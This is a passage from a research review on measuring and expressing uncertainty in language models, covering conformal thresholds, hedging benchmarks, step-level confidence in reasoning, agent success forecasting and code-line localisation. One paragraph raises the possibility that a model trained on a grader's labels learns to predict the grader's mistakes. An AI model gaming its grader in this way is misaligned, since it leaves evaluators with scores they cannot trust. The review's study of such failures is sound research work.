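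Chen and colleagues also found that the guarantee could fail when the labelled answers differed from the new ones. Thresholds set on GPT-4's claims could miss their targets on answers from Qwen3-4B, especially on mathematics problems. The success rate fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Putting the same proportion of false claims in the labelled data brought the success rate back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

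The test with planted claims was deliberately harsh because it used only falsehoods that the model accepted as something it might have written. Changing the model is much more common, and anyone who upgrades a model without setting the threshold again could lose the guarantee in the same way.

Better confidence scores are one way to address the complaint about empty answers, and they needn't take more computation. Chen and colleagues found that a small entailment model did at least as well as asking a language model for its confidence, using less than 1% of the computation. Another option is to lower the target and report the new level, if the user can tolerate the added risk.

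*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes using labelled data to make reliable and useful answers more likely during sampling, instead of cutting answers afterwards. This is appealing for tasks where a partial answer is worthless, such as writing a program that won't run with lines missing. The method still needs suitable labelled data, so it doesn't by itself solve the problem of changing requests.

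Cherian and colleagues can protect the guarantee against some changes, such as a higher share of questions about obscure people, if someone specifies them in advance. For an unforeseen change, the practical remedy is to label new answers and reset the threshold. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, labelling 99 new biographies would cost about $400, but someone would first have to notice that the requests had changed.

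## Stating uncertainty in the text itself

A program can use a confidence score to delete a claim or send it to a checker, usually without showing the score to the reader. A hedge, as in "Curie probably won the chemistry prize in 1912", is part of the text, so its usefulness also depends on whether readers notice it, how they interpret it and what they decide to do about it.

There are three ways to test a hedge:

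- Factual calibration: the wording should match how often the claims are correct.
- Faithfulness: the wording should match the model's own confidence. A model that would give another date half the time if asked again shouldn't write "certainly".
- Usefulness: the hedge should help the reader make a better decision, such as which date to look up.

An expression of confidence can pass one test and fail another. If a model gives the wrong date, 1912, in every sample and writes "certainly 1912", the wording is faithful to the model's confidence but the claim is false. If it writes "I'm 60% sure" before every claim, its hedges may be calibrated, but they don't help the reader tell which claims are more likely to be true.

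The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is.

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Whether a model should hedge also depends on how much worse a confident error is than a hedged one. If the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, a model that is more than 50% sure does best by answering without hedging, a less certain model does best by not answering, and hedging never beats both. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead, hedging is the best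 choice when the model is between 50% and 83% sure.

### Judging a text by its reader's forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, gave the first full treatment of hedging in long answers. In their definition, a reader sees a paragraph by the model and later uses it to assign a probability to each possible answer to a question on the same topic. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if those probabilities are calibrated.

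This avoids assigning one fixed meaning to "likely", because it uses the probability the reader infers from the word. It also connects hedges to decisions. For example, a doctor with calibrated forecasts of a patient's condition can correctly estimate, on average, how much harm each treatment would do. But a text that is calibrated for one reader may not be for another.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

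1. The untrained model writes many paragraphs on a topic. Another language model summarises them in one paragraph, with a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared. Llama then learns to write such summaries directly.
2. Llama writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to forecast the answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that this reader gives the correct answer, so reinforcement learning favours paragraphs that lead to good forecasts.

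For example, the trained model wrote that there was a 75% chance that a book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel was *Treasure Island* and a 15% chance that it was *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. *Treasure Island* is correct, so a reader who adopted these numbers would receive a reward of ln 0.75, or −0.29. If the other book had been correct, the reward would have been −1.90.

The comparison model, also based on Llama 2 7B, had been through reinforcement learning for correct answers but not for hedging. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE:

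| Test | Trained for correctness | Stage 1 only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Biographies, individual claims | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The human results are the most valuable because they show that ordinary people can extract calibrated forecasts from the text. But the readers were told to ignore what they already knew, and many of the hedges were percentages, which are easy to copy. The experiment didn't test whether people make better choices when they can also use their own knowledge.

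The comparison also makes the method look better than it should. In every row, the accuracy and ECE of the model trained for correctness add up to 1, because readers took its unhedged statements as certain. Its ECE is simply its error rate, and almost any hedging would have lowered it. The trivia results are more convincing, because the fully trained model used a wide range of confidences and its accuracy followed them closely, which it couldn't have achieved by putting the same hedge on every answer.

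Biographies were harder, with an ECE of 0.266 even after both stages. The model had never trained on them, so some loss of calibration was likely. Band and colleagues also suggest that part of the gain in accuracy came from less precise claims. The model's paragraph on Rory Byrne, a racing-car designer born in South Africa, uses "certain" for the claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 and "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland" for his birthplace.

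Models can also state uncertainty in their text without being trained to do so. GPT-4 reached 80.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.119 on trivia after seeing eight example summaries that included confidences.

### Making every model cover the same facts

If two models write freely about *The Godfather*, one may hedge about its awards while the other discusses only the plot. Counting their hedges wouldn't show which model handles uncertainty better, because they are uncertain about different things. A model can also hedge on trivial details but not on the important facts.

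*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by specifying what each answer must cover. One request is for a paragraph on the film *V for Vendetta* that includes its running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Each aspect also has its own short question and reference answer, so the benchmark can compare how a model treats the same fact in a paragraph and in a short answer.

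The researchers took the entities and answers from Wikidata. To cover both famous and obscure entities, they chose some with many recorded properties and some with few. They kept the most common properties in each field as aspects and removed unsuitable ones, such as database numbers, by hand. This gave them 3,932 long questions about 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, with more than 20,000 short questions.

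The model first answers each short question five times at temperature 1, to test what it knows. An aspect is "unknown" if all five answers are wrong, and "known" otherwise. The model is then told to write a long answer and express uncertainty about any aspect it is unsure of. GPT-4o labels each aspect as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Two people checked 100 samples and found that GPT-4o's error rate on long answers was 5%.

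As an example of the five metrics, take a model that knows 15 of 20 aspects. It states 12 of them correctly, gets two wrong and hedges one. Of the five it doesn't know, it gets four wrong and hedges one.

| Metric | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Correct share of the aspects stated without a hedge | 12 ÷ 18 = 0.67 |
| Uncertain accuracy | Unknown share of the hedged aspects | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
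| Known to correct rate | Share of known aspects stated correctly | 12 ÷ 15 = 0.80 |
| Unknown to uncertain rate | Share of unknown aspects hedged | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20 |
| Expression accuracy | Share of all aspects handled properly | 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65 |

In long answers, the ten models in the study hedged only 0.8% to 6.0% of the aspects they didn't know, despite being explicitly instructed to hedge them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly stated 96.1% of the aspects it knew, the highest share of any model, but hedged only 1.0% of those it didn't know. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

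Yang and colleagues conclude that open models hedge less often than closed ones but more accurately. Part of this accuracy is a side effect of knowing less. A model that hedged at random would have an uncertain accuracy equal to its share of unknown aspects, which we can work out from the other metrics:

| Model, long answers | Unknown aspects | Unknown aspects hedged | Hedges that fall on unknown aspects |
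|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 2.1% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 23% | 0.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 51% | 4.0% | 57.8% |

Qwen2-7B had the highest uncertain accuracy of the ten models, but its hedges were only slightly better than random. GPT-4 hedged most often and placed its hedges no better than chance. Llama-3-70B's hedges were clearly better than random, but by the same calculation it hedged only about one aspect in 200.

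Uncertain accuracy is also too strict a measure of whether a hedge was sensible, because UNCLE sets a low cut-off for counting a fact as known. A model that gives the right date only once in five tries has good reason to hedge, but UNCLE classes the date as known and counts the hedge as a mistake.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on pairs of long answers. The preferred answer stated correct claims without hedging and replaced wrong ones with statements of uncertainty, while the rejected answer hedged the correct claims and asserted the wrong ones. After this training, the model hedged 40.7% of unknown aspects, up from 1.1%. But the share of known aspects that it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%, so expression accuracy barely changed, rising from 50.7% to 51.1%. Adding short questions to the training data raised expression accuracy slightly more, to 53.6%.

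Training on long answers carried over to short questions, where the model hedged 71.3% of unknown aspects. Training only on short questions raised the share of unknown aspects hedged in long answers to just 13.4%. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" to a short question may therefore still assert the same fact in a long answer.

### Writing a number after each sentence

A model can also rate its confidence in each sentence as it writes. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow each sentence with a confidence score from 0 to 10. Readers can see the score, and software can hide it or act on it. This needs no extra samples or questions, unlike asking about each claim after the answer is complete.

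LoVeC trains the model using reinforcement learning with a logarithmic reward. For a false sentence, the penalty is 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.11 at 0.1. The model therefore receives only a small penalty for a false sentence if it gives it a low confidence score. One version of LoVeC uses GRPO, which generates several answers and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The other uses DPO, which learns from pairs of answers that contain the same sentences but different confidence scores, one set from a fact-checker and the other random.

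LoVeC avoids UNCLE's comparison problem in a different way, with a test in which the model scores a fixed text sentence by sentence. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on biographies, alongside LUQ, which compares several samples:

| Method | Brier score | ECE-M | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| Imitation of correct scores only | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.560 |
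| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.647 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.656 |

LoVeC was much better calibrated than LUQ but ranked sentences only slightly better. Its main advantage is that it ran about 20 times as fast. Combining DPO with LUQ raised the rank correlation by about five points on average, so the two methods detect partly different errors.

Imitation training probably does worse because it treats the scores as unrelated words, so when the right score is 10, it penalizes 9 as much as 0. After one false sentence, the imitation-trained model's most probable score was 0 and its second most probable was 10, while the GRPO model's most probable scores were 2, 3 and 4.

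When a sentence is only partly right, its number still doesn't tell the reader which part to doubt.

### Whether hedges match the model's own confidence

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that faithfulness is a more achievable goal than eliminating errors. In their example, a model whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71 would have to discard 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. A model that hedges can keep those answers and present them as guesses. To do so, it only needs to detect its own uncertainty, not determine whether each answer is correct.

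The argument is strongest for errors that vary between samples. Yona and colleagues accept that a model can faithfully express confidence in a wrong answer, and call such errors "honest mistakes". Readers most need help with these errors, and making hedges more faithful does not fix them. Yona and colleagues also limit their analysis to short factual questions.

Researchers usually measure a statement's faithfulness by comparing its confidence, which is the share of further samples that don't contradict it, with its decisiveness, which is how sure the wording sounds. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains a common score, cMFG, which groups answers by confidence and averages the agreement between confidence and decisiveness over the groups. A score of 1 means that the two match exactly, and 0.5 means that they are unrelated. Without the grouping,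 a model that is usually confident could score well by never hedging.

Decisiveness depends on how people understand the words, so a model could score badly only because it uses "perhaps" in an unusual way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allow for this by interpreting each hedge according to how the model itself uses it. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they calculated the average confidence of the sentences in which a model used each hedge.

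The dictionaries were unstable. For GPT-5, the meaning of a hedge estimated on one set of questions was off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. Different hedges also meant nearly the same thing. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their average confidences was 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers can therefore learn something from whether these models hedge, but little from whether they choose "probably" or "I think". The prompts asked for succinct answers, so hedges in long answers may follow a different pattern.

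One remedy is to score confidence first and choose the wording afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model to give each sentence a confidence score that matches how consistent the sentence is across sampled answers. The model also predicts how faithful its scores are, and accurate predictions increase the reward for answers that are more faithful than average. Another model then turns the scores into hedges suited to the audience.

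They report that the extra feedback improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. On qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, human judges also preferred the rewritten hedges to those from the best existing method 96% of the time. That is good evidence that the text reads well, but it doesn't show that readers made better decisions.

### What "probably" means to a reader

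Even a faithful hedge can mislead a reader who understands it differently. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) recruited ten native speakers of each of seven languages. Each person read 80 answers that GPT-5 mini had written with different hedges and, for each answer, gave the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have.

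Readers gave ranges that averaged 0.23 wide in English and 0.29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers attributed more confidence to the weakest hedges than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers attributed less to the strongest ones. Some of these differences may come from the answers, since the model wrote different hedges in each language.

The study probably understates how much readers disagree. It excluded six of the 70 readers because their lowest figure for a strong expression was under 40% or their highest figure for a weak one was over 60%. Some were surely careless, but others may have understood the words differently.

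Percentages would remove much of the ambiguity, but they don't make the model's confidence more accurate. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that the models' stated numbers were less well calibrated than their hedges, and that token probabilities were the best calibrated. Readers may also think "73%" is more precise than it is. A sensible compromise is a small set of phrases with a stated range for each, such as "likely (60–80%)", provided someone has checked the ranges against how often the claims are true.

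### Too many hedges, or the wrong lesson

Training a model to hedge can easily make it hedge too much, and a test that looks only at what the model doesn't know will miss this. In UNCLE, Llama-3-8B was trained on examples of answers with and without expressions of uncertainty. On short questions, it then hedged 92.1% of unknown aspects but stated only 13.9% of known ones correctly.

Users may also find constant hedging annoying and take it for incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can flag one date or one line of code in a long answer and leave the rest unhedged. They are right, but this works only if the model can identify which claims are doubtful.

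Another risk is that training teaches a model to hedge whenever a person is obscure, whether or not it knows the facts. Its hedges might be fairly well calibrated, but they would mislead readers about the few obscure people it knows well. Within-answer AUROC would detect this problem.

A model can also learn to predict its grader's mistakes. This could have happened with the DPO version of LoVeC, because GPT-4o both supplied its training labels and judged its test answers. The GRPO version used a copy of the model itself as the grader during training and did about as well when GPT-4o judged it, so learning GPT-4o's mistakes is less likely to explain the DPO version's results. A stricter test would use human verdicts on claims that the two graders label differently.

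## Long reasoning and agent runs

If a biography of Marie Curie gives the wrong year for a prize, its other claims can still be right and useful, but a wrong number early in a calculation usually makes everything computed from it wrong. In agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as searching the web or booking a flight, a wrong action also changes what the model sees next. An agent that books a flight for the wrong date gets a confirmation for that date and bases its later steps on it.

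### One error in five steps

Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils, throws away 6 broken pencils and divides the rest equally among 5 classes. Each class pays €0.50 per pencil from a budget of €20. How much does each class have left? A model makes a mistake in the first step:

| Step | What the model writes | Correct value | Valid, given the steps before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 8 = 86 pencils | 96 | No |
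| 2 | 86 − 6 = 80 unbroken pencils | 90 | Yes |
| 3 | 80 ÷ 5 = 16 pencils per class | 18 | Yes |
| 4 | 16 × €0.50 = €8 per class | €9 | Yes |
| 5 | €20 − €8 = €12 left | €11 | Yes |

Four of the five steps are valid, but all five values are wrong. A confidence of 0.95 in step 4 is reasonable if it refers to the claim that 16 × €0.50 is €8, but far too high if it refers to the claim that each class pays €8. Researchers who study step confidence therefore have to specify which of these they measure.

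The model might also notice after step 3 that 12 × 8 is 96, redo the calculation and finish with €11. The final answer would then be right even though step 1 is wrong. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, examined 2,017 mathematics solutions that contained an error and found that 231 of them still reached the right answer.

*ChainUQ* (2026) handles both cases by labeling the conclusion and the steps separately. A stronger language model checks whether the given information supports each step, whether the step is consistent with earlier ones, and whether it helps support the conclusion. Step 2 above is consistent with step 1, but it should fail the first check because the problem doesn't support a total of 80 pencils.

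### Reasoning budgets and stated confidence

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, asked whether longer reasoning makes a model overconfident. They wrote 47 questions with tempting wrong answers, such as whether all C are A if all A are B and all B are C. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question under four instructions, which stood for reasoning budgets of about 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. The instruction for the smallest budget was to answer directly, and the instruction for the largest was to explore several approaches and check the work. A follow-up prompt asked the model for its confidence between 0 and 1.

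The paper reports accuracy and the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Adding the two gives the average confidence:

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 |

The model was about half as overconfident with heavy reasoning as with none, because its accuracy rose a lot while its stated confidence barely changed. That confidence was already near its maximum without reasoning.

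Hiremath and Hiremath conclude instead that calibration was worst with light reasoning, because they rely on ECE. Their ECEs range from 0.015 to 0.104, which is impossible if the gaps in the table are right. By their own formula, ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, because sorting answers into bins only keeps overconfidence and underconfidence from cancelling out. Either some of the figures are wrong or they come from different data, so I wouldn't rely on the claim that a little reasoning harms calibration.

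The sample is also weak because only 574 of the study's 1,368 responses were usable answers to the trap questions. Excluding replies such as "moderately confident" may have inflated the average confidence. The study included a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, but only without reasoning.

The study also labels only final answers, so it can't show which steps deserved less confidence. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measures confidence at successive steps but also labels only final answers. It rightly treats its results as forecasts of whether the final answer will be correct. At the start of the reasoning, agreement among five sampled answers predicted this only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.547).

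### Confidence in each reasoning step

Theron used step labels. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and, after each step, stated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each solution, using a reference solution but without seeing the stated confidences. Theron checked 30 solutions by hand and agreed with Claude on 28.

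The models' confidence almost never dropped much when they made a mistake. At the first wrong step, average confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95.1% to 99.9% across the models. Confidence dropped by at least 10 points at 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

Theron counts every step after a solution goes wrong as off track, so later steps are labelled off track more often. The step number alone therefore predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. Comparing only steps with the same number removes this effect, much as within-answer AUROC removes differences between topics. In that comparison, the confidence in everything so far had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56.

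Theron also replaced the confidences at the first error with 10% or 95% and let the models continue. Llama then reached the right answer 20.8% of the time with 10%, compared with 10.6% with 95%. But when the step was correct, the low confidence made Llama abandon good reasoning, and its success rate fell from 81.8% to 68.8%. Lowering the confidence gains 10.2 points after a wrong step and loses 13.0 after a correct one, so a monitor would have to be right about 56% of the time when it lowers the confidence (13.0 ÷ 23.2) to do more good than harm. The models could respond to a warning but rarely produced one themselves. They are small and not specially trained to reason, so current reasoning models may do better.

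Other solutions to the same problem can provide a better warning. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) samples 20 solutions per problem and keeps those with the right final answer. The simpler of its two methods gives a step high confidence if similar steps appear in these correct solutions. The other represents each solution as a graph of intermediate results and trains a small network to recognise the parts it shares with correct solutions.

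These are the ranges of AUROC for steps over three models:

| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Questions that combine several facts (MoreHopQA) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.40–0.53 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Best match by entailment | 0.66–0.75 | 0.49–0.67 | 0.52–0.60 |
| Graph method | 0.69–0.79 | 0.65–0.81 | 0.58–0.69 |

The graph method works best when solutions have more structure to compare, though its results on competition mathematics are modest. It learns from final-answer labels, so a solution that corrects a mistake and reaches the right answer can train it to rate the mistaken step as correct. Liu and colleagues also tested both methods on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step of GPT-4's solutions, and report that both identified incorrect steps well.

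When the correct answers are unknown, a majority vote among the samples can determine which solutions to learn from. On MoreHopQA, this lowered the graph method's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.78 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and from 0.65 to 0.57 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose majority answers were much less reliable.

A language model that judges steps can also be uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) samples several reasoned verdicts on each step and measures how much they disagree. Steps where the verdicts disagree would be good ones for a human to check.

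### Forecasting success during an agent's run

An agent's confidence is most useful before the agent does something irreversible. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test that confidence throughout a run. They also classify 120 papers by what the uncertainty is about, how a method estimates it, and where in an agent's work it arises.

In one protocol, the agent states after every step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE) then compares all of these forecasts with the final outcomes. It doesn't need labels for individual steps, but forecasts that are too low at some steps can cancel out forecasts that are too high at others. On 300 HotpotQA questions, which require an agent to combine facts from several documents, Qwen2.5-32B had a TC-ECE of 0.125, even though its forecasts were 17 percentage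 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth.

Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap at each stage, with its sign, and comparing the forecasts with a baseline that knows only the step number. They also tested two smaller models on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore:

| Agent and task | Stated forecast: TC-ECE | Stated forecast: AUROC | Step number: TC-ECE | Step number: AUROC |
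|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.046 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.021 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

The step number predicts failure well on ALFWorld because successful runs tend to finish early, while failing ones continue to the limit. But every run that reaches step 30 gets the same score, so an operator can't use it to choose which of two such runs to stop. Llama's own forecasts were misleading because its confidence was higher in runs that failed. Recalibrating the forecasts reduced TC-ECE to less than 0.001, but only by making them nearly constant.

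On the same HotpotQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-32B (71.7% compared with 65.7%) but wasn't better calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248. Its forecasts did rank runs better than the step number, which was no better than chance for this model.

Agents in ALFWorld also had trouble recovering from mistakes. ALFWorld includes a planner that can calculate the agent's distance from its goal, and Lin and colleagues counted a step as an error if it increased that distance. Qwen3.5-9B made its first error about 35% of the way through a run on average, and Llama about 20%. Their stated confidence in that action was about 0.85. In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been, yet only 8% to 10% of these runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps used to undo the error, although harder tasks probably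 cause both more errors and more failures.

Errors cluster in some runs, as they do with claims. After 20 steps, 62% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs were still free of errors, more than the 49% expected from multiplying together each step's average accuracy.

### Scoring a completed run

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, predict the same outcome, but only after the run is complete. They tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and MiniMax-M3, on 478 tasks from four datasets. In these tasks, agents use software tools, in some cases to help simulated airline, shop or telephone customers.

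Researchers compared three families of methods. Token-probability methods score each action by the probabilities of its tokens, then combine the scores. Self-assessment methods have the model read the transcript up to its last action and judge whether it succeeded. Consistency methods run the task three more times and compare the final messages, the actions, or the outcomes as judged by another model.

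| Method | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.628 | 0.725 | None |
| Self-assessment | 0.691 | 0.885 | One model call |
| Same final message | 0.603 | 0.832 | Three more runs |
| Similar actions | 0.705 | 0.849 | Three more runs |
| Same outcome, according to a judge | 0.686 | 0.868 | Three more runs and three judge calls |

Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best version of each family for each model and dataset after seeing the results, which raises the averages of families with many versions. Similar actions had four versions and token probabilities had more, but the outcome judge had only one, so its 0.686 is stronger relative to the other families than it appears. The margins of error are also wide, typically about ±0.10.

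How well token probabilities measure uncertainty depends heavily on how a program combines them across steps. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telephone tasks, averaging the sequence probabilities of all actions gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first action gave 0.23. On the customer-service tasks, more complex rules that pass uncertainty from step to step did worse than using only the last action.

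Consistency is still a poor signal when a model usually fails. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the telephone tasks, so the judge mostly compared failures with each other, and the judge's AUROC fell to 0.34. Self-assessment is a sensible default when extra runs are too expensive, but it needs testing on each task, since the AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks.

### Finding the faulty line in code

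Code seems easier to judge because a computer can run it. Tests show whether a program gives the right output for the inputs they cover. A function that calculates an average can pass every test and still crash on an empty list if no test includes one. Tests also can't check a requirement that nobody wrote down, and a failed test doesn't show which line to fix.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) trained probes on hidden states to predict whether a program is correct and which lines are wrong. The best probe for whole programs, trained with test results as labels, had an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. To label individual lines, Klassert created repaired versions of the incorrect programs and used the differences.

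In the best setting, the three most suspicious lines in a program known to be wrong included a faulty one 81% of the time. Finding faulty lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs was much harder. Klassert therefore suggests scoring the whole program first and ranking its lines only if the program looks risky.

The 81% is promising, but how good it is depends on the length of the programs. Three lines chosen at random from a six-line function would include its only faulty line half the time. The labels are also somewhat arbitrary, since a programmer can often fix the same bug in more than one place. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) has a similar target and includes a prompt for a model to estimate how likely each line is to be correct and remain unedited, although a repair can also change harmless lines.

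### What carries over from claims

Much of the evaluation used for written answers also applies to reasoning and agent runs, including within-answer AUROC for steps or lines and error bars from resampling whole runs. Every comparison should include the step number because it plays the same role as length does in written answers.

Checking each step on its own doesn't work for long reasoning, because a step can be true and still rely on an earlier mistake. For example, "80 ÷ 5 = 16" is true even if there aren't 80 pencils. Filtering is also harder because, as with proofs, a program that deletes a doubtful step must also delete the steps that rely on it. If the step was an action, such as sending an email, deleting it from the transcript won't undo it.

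Sampling also becomes harder. Generating ten more biographies takes only computation, but rerunning an agent that sends emails or deletes files has real consequences unless it runs in a simulation. Methods that score a single run avoid this problem, but their warnings still need to come early enough for someone to act on them. Neither agent study tested whether acting on the scores led to better outcomes.

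## What existing benchmarks measure

Three large benchmarks for comparing uncertainty methods cover different parts of the problem. LM-Polygraph mostly tests methods on short outputs. A benchmark of scientific questions has long answers but marks only their conclusions. SALT marks every part of a long answer, but each of its questions has only one correct answer.

### LM-Polygraph

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compared nearly 30 uncertainty methods. Its main measure was the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), where a score of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Vashurin's later UNCERTAINTY-LINE study used the same main measure.

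The benchmark has four sets of questions (CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K), two sets of translations into English and one set of news summaries. Correct answers average three or four tokens in CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU. Reference translations and summaries average 30 to 34 tokens, and GSM8K mathematics solutions average about 129. Each output gets a single quality score.

The best method depended on the length of the output. These are PRRs for two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, over all seven datasets:

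| Method | 1–2 characters | 25–85 characters | 211–1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| DegMat | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

DegMat samples several outputs, compares every pair with an entailment model and measures how strongly they agree overall. SAR combines token probabilities with similarity between samples and gives less weight to irrelevant words. Both hold up much better on longer outputs than sequence probability does. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the columns also contain different tasks. Answers of one or two characters, for example, are mostly multiple-choice letters.

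The results also depended on how quality was measured. On summaries, a score called conditional PMI was far ahead of every other method when quality was measured by ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap, but not when it was measured by AlignScore, a model that checks factual consistency. P(True) did badly throughout, perhaps because the models were small. In a separate test of models tuned to follow instructions, stated confidence beat the other methods on MMLU but lost to sampling on CoQA and TriviaQA.

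LM-Polygraph also tests ways to turn a raw score into a confidence. Vashurin and colleagues recommend a form of isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to fit a curve that rises with the raw score. It was much better calibrated than simple rescaling. It also kept the outputs in the same order, which replacing each score with the average for its bin did not.

Claims are labelled individually only in biographies of 100 people, which four models wrote in English, Arabic, Russian or Chinese. GPT-4 extracted and labelled the claims. Claim-conditioned probability had the highest AUROC in English, Arabic and Russian (0.67 to 0.74) and tied with P(True) in Chinese (0.61).

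Claim-conditioned probability beat weak competitors in the claim test, which included only P(True) and methods based on token probabilities. Vashurin and colleagues left out sampling methods because other sampled biographies might not mention the claim being scored. Such omissions do cause errors, but sampling methods have still worked well. In Fan and colleagues' later comparison, simply counting the samples that supported a claim did far better than claim-conditioned probability.

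The labels also vary in quality. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 98% of 97 English claims and on 89% of claims in each of the other languages. Annotators judged 15.6% of the Russian sample false, so a checker that accepted every claim would have agreed with them 84% of the time. GPT-4 rejected 58.6% of all the Russian claims, which suggests that the sample wasn't representative.

### Long scientific answers with one verdict

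Müller and colleagues describe their benchmark as covering 685,000 responses from up to 20 models, but these figures come from two different experiments. Twenty models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and 12 models wrote the 685,000 long responses.

The single-letter experiment measured the probability that models gave each answer letter on MMLU, GPQA and multiple-choice versions of two other datasets. It compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions and, where available, versions trained to reason. A base model might give the four letters probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. After instruction tuning, many models gave nearly all the probability to one letter on almost every question, whether or not that letter was correct. Mistral's models were the main exception.

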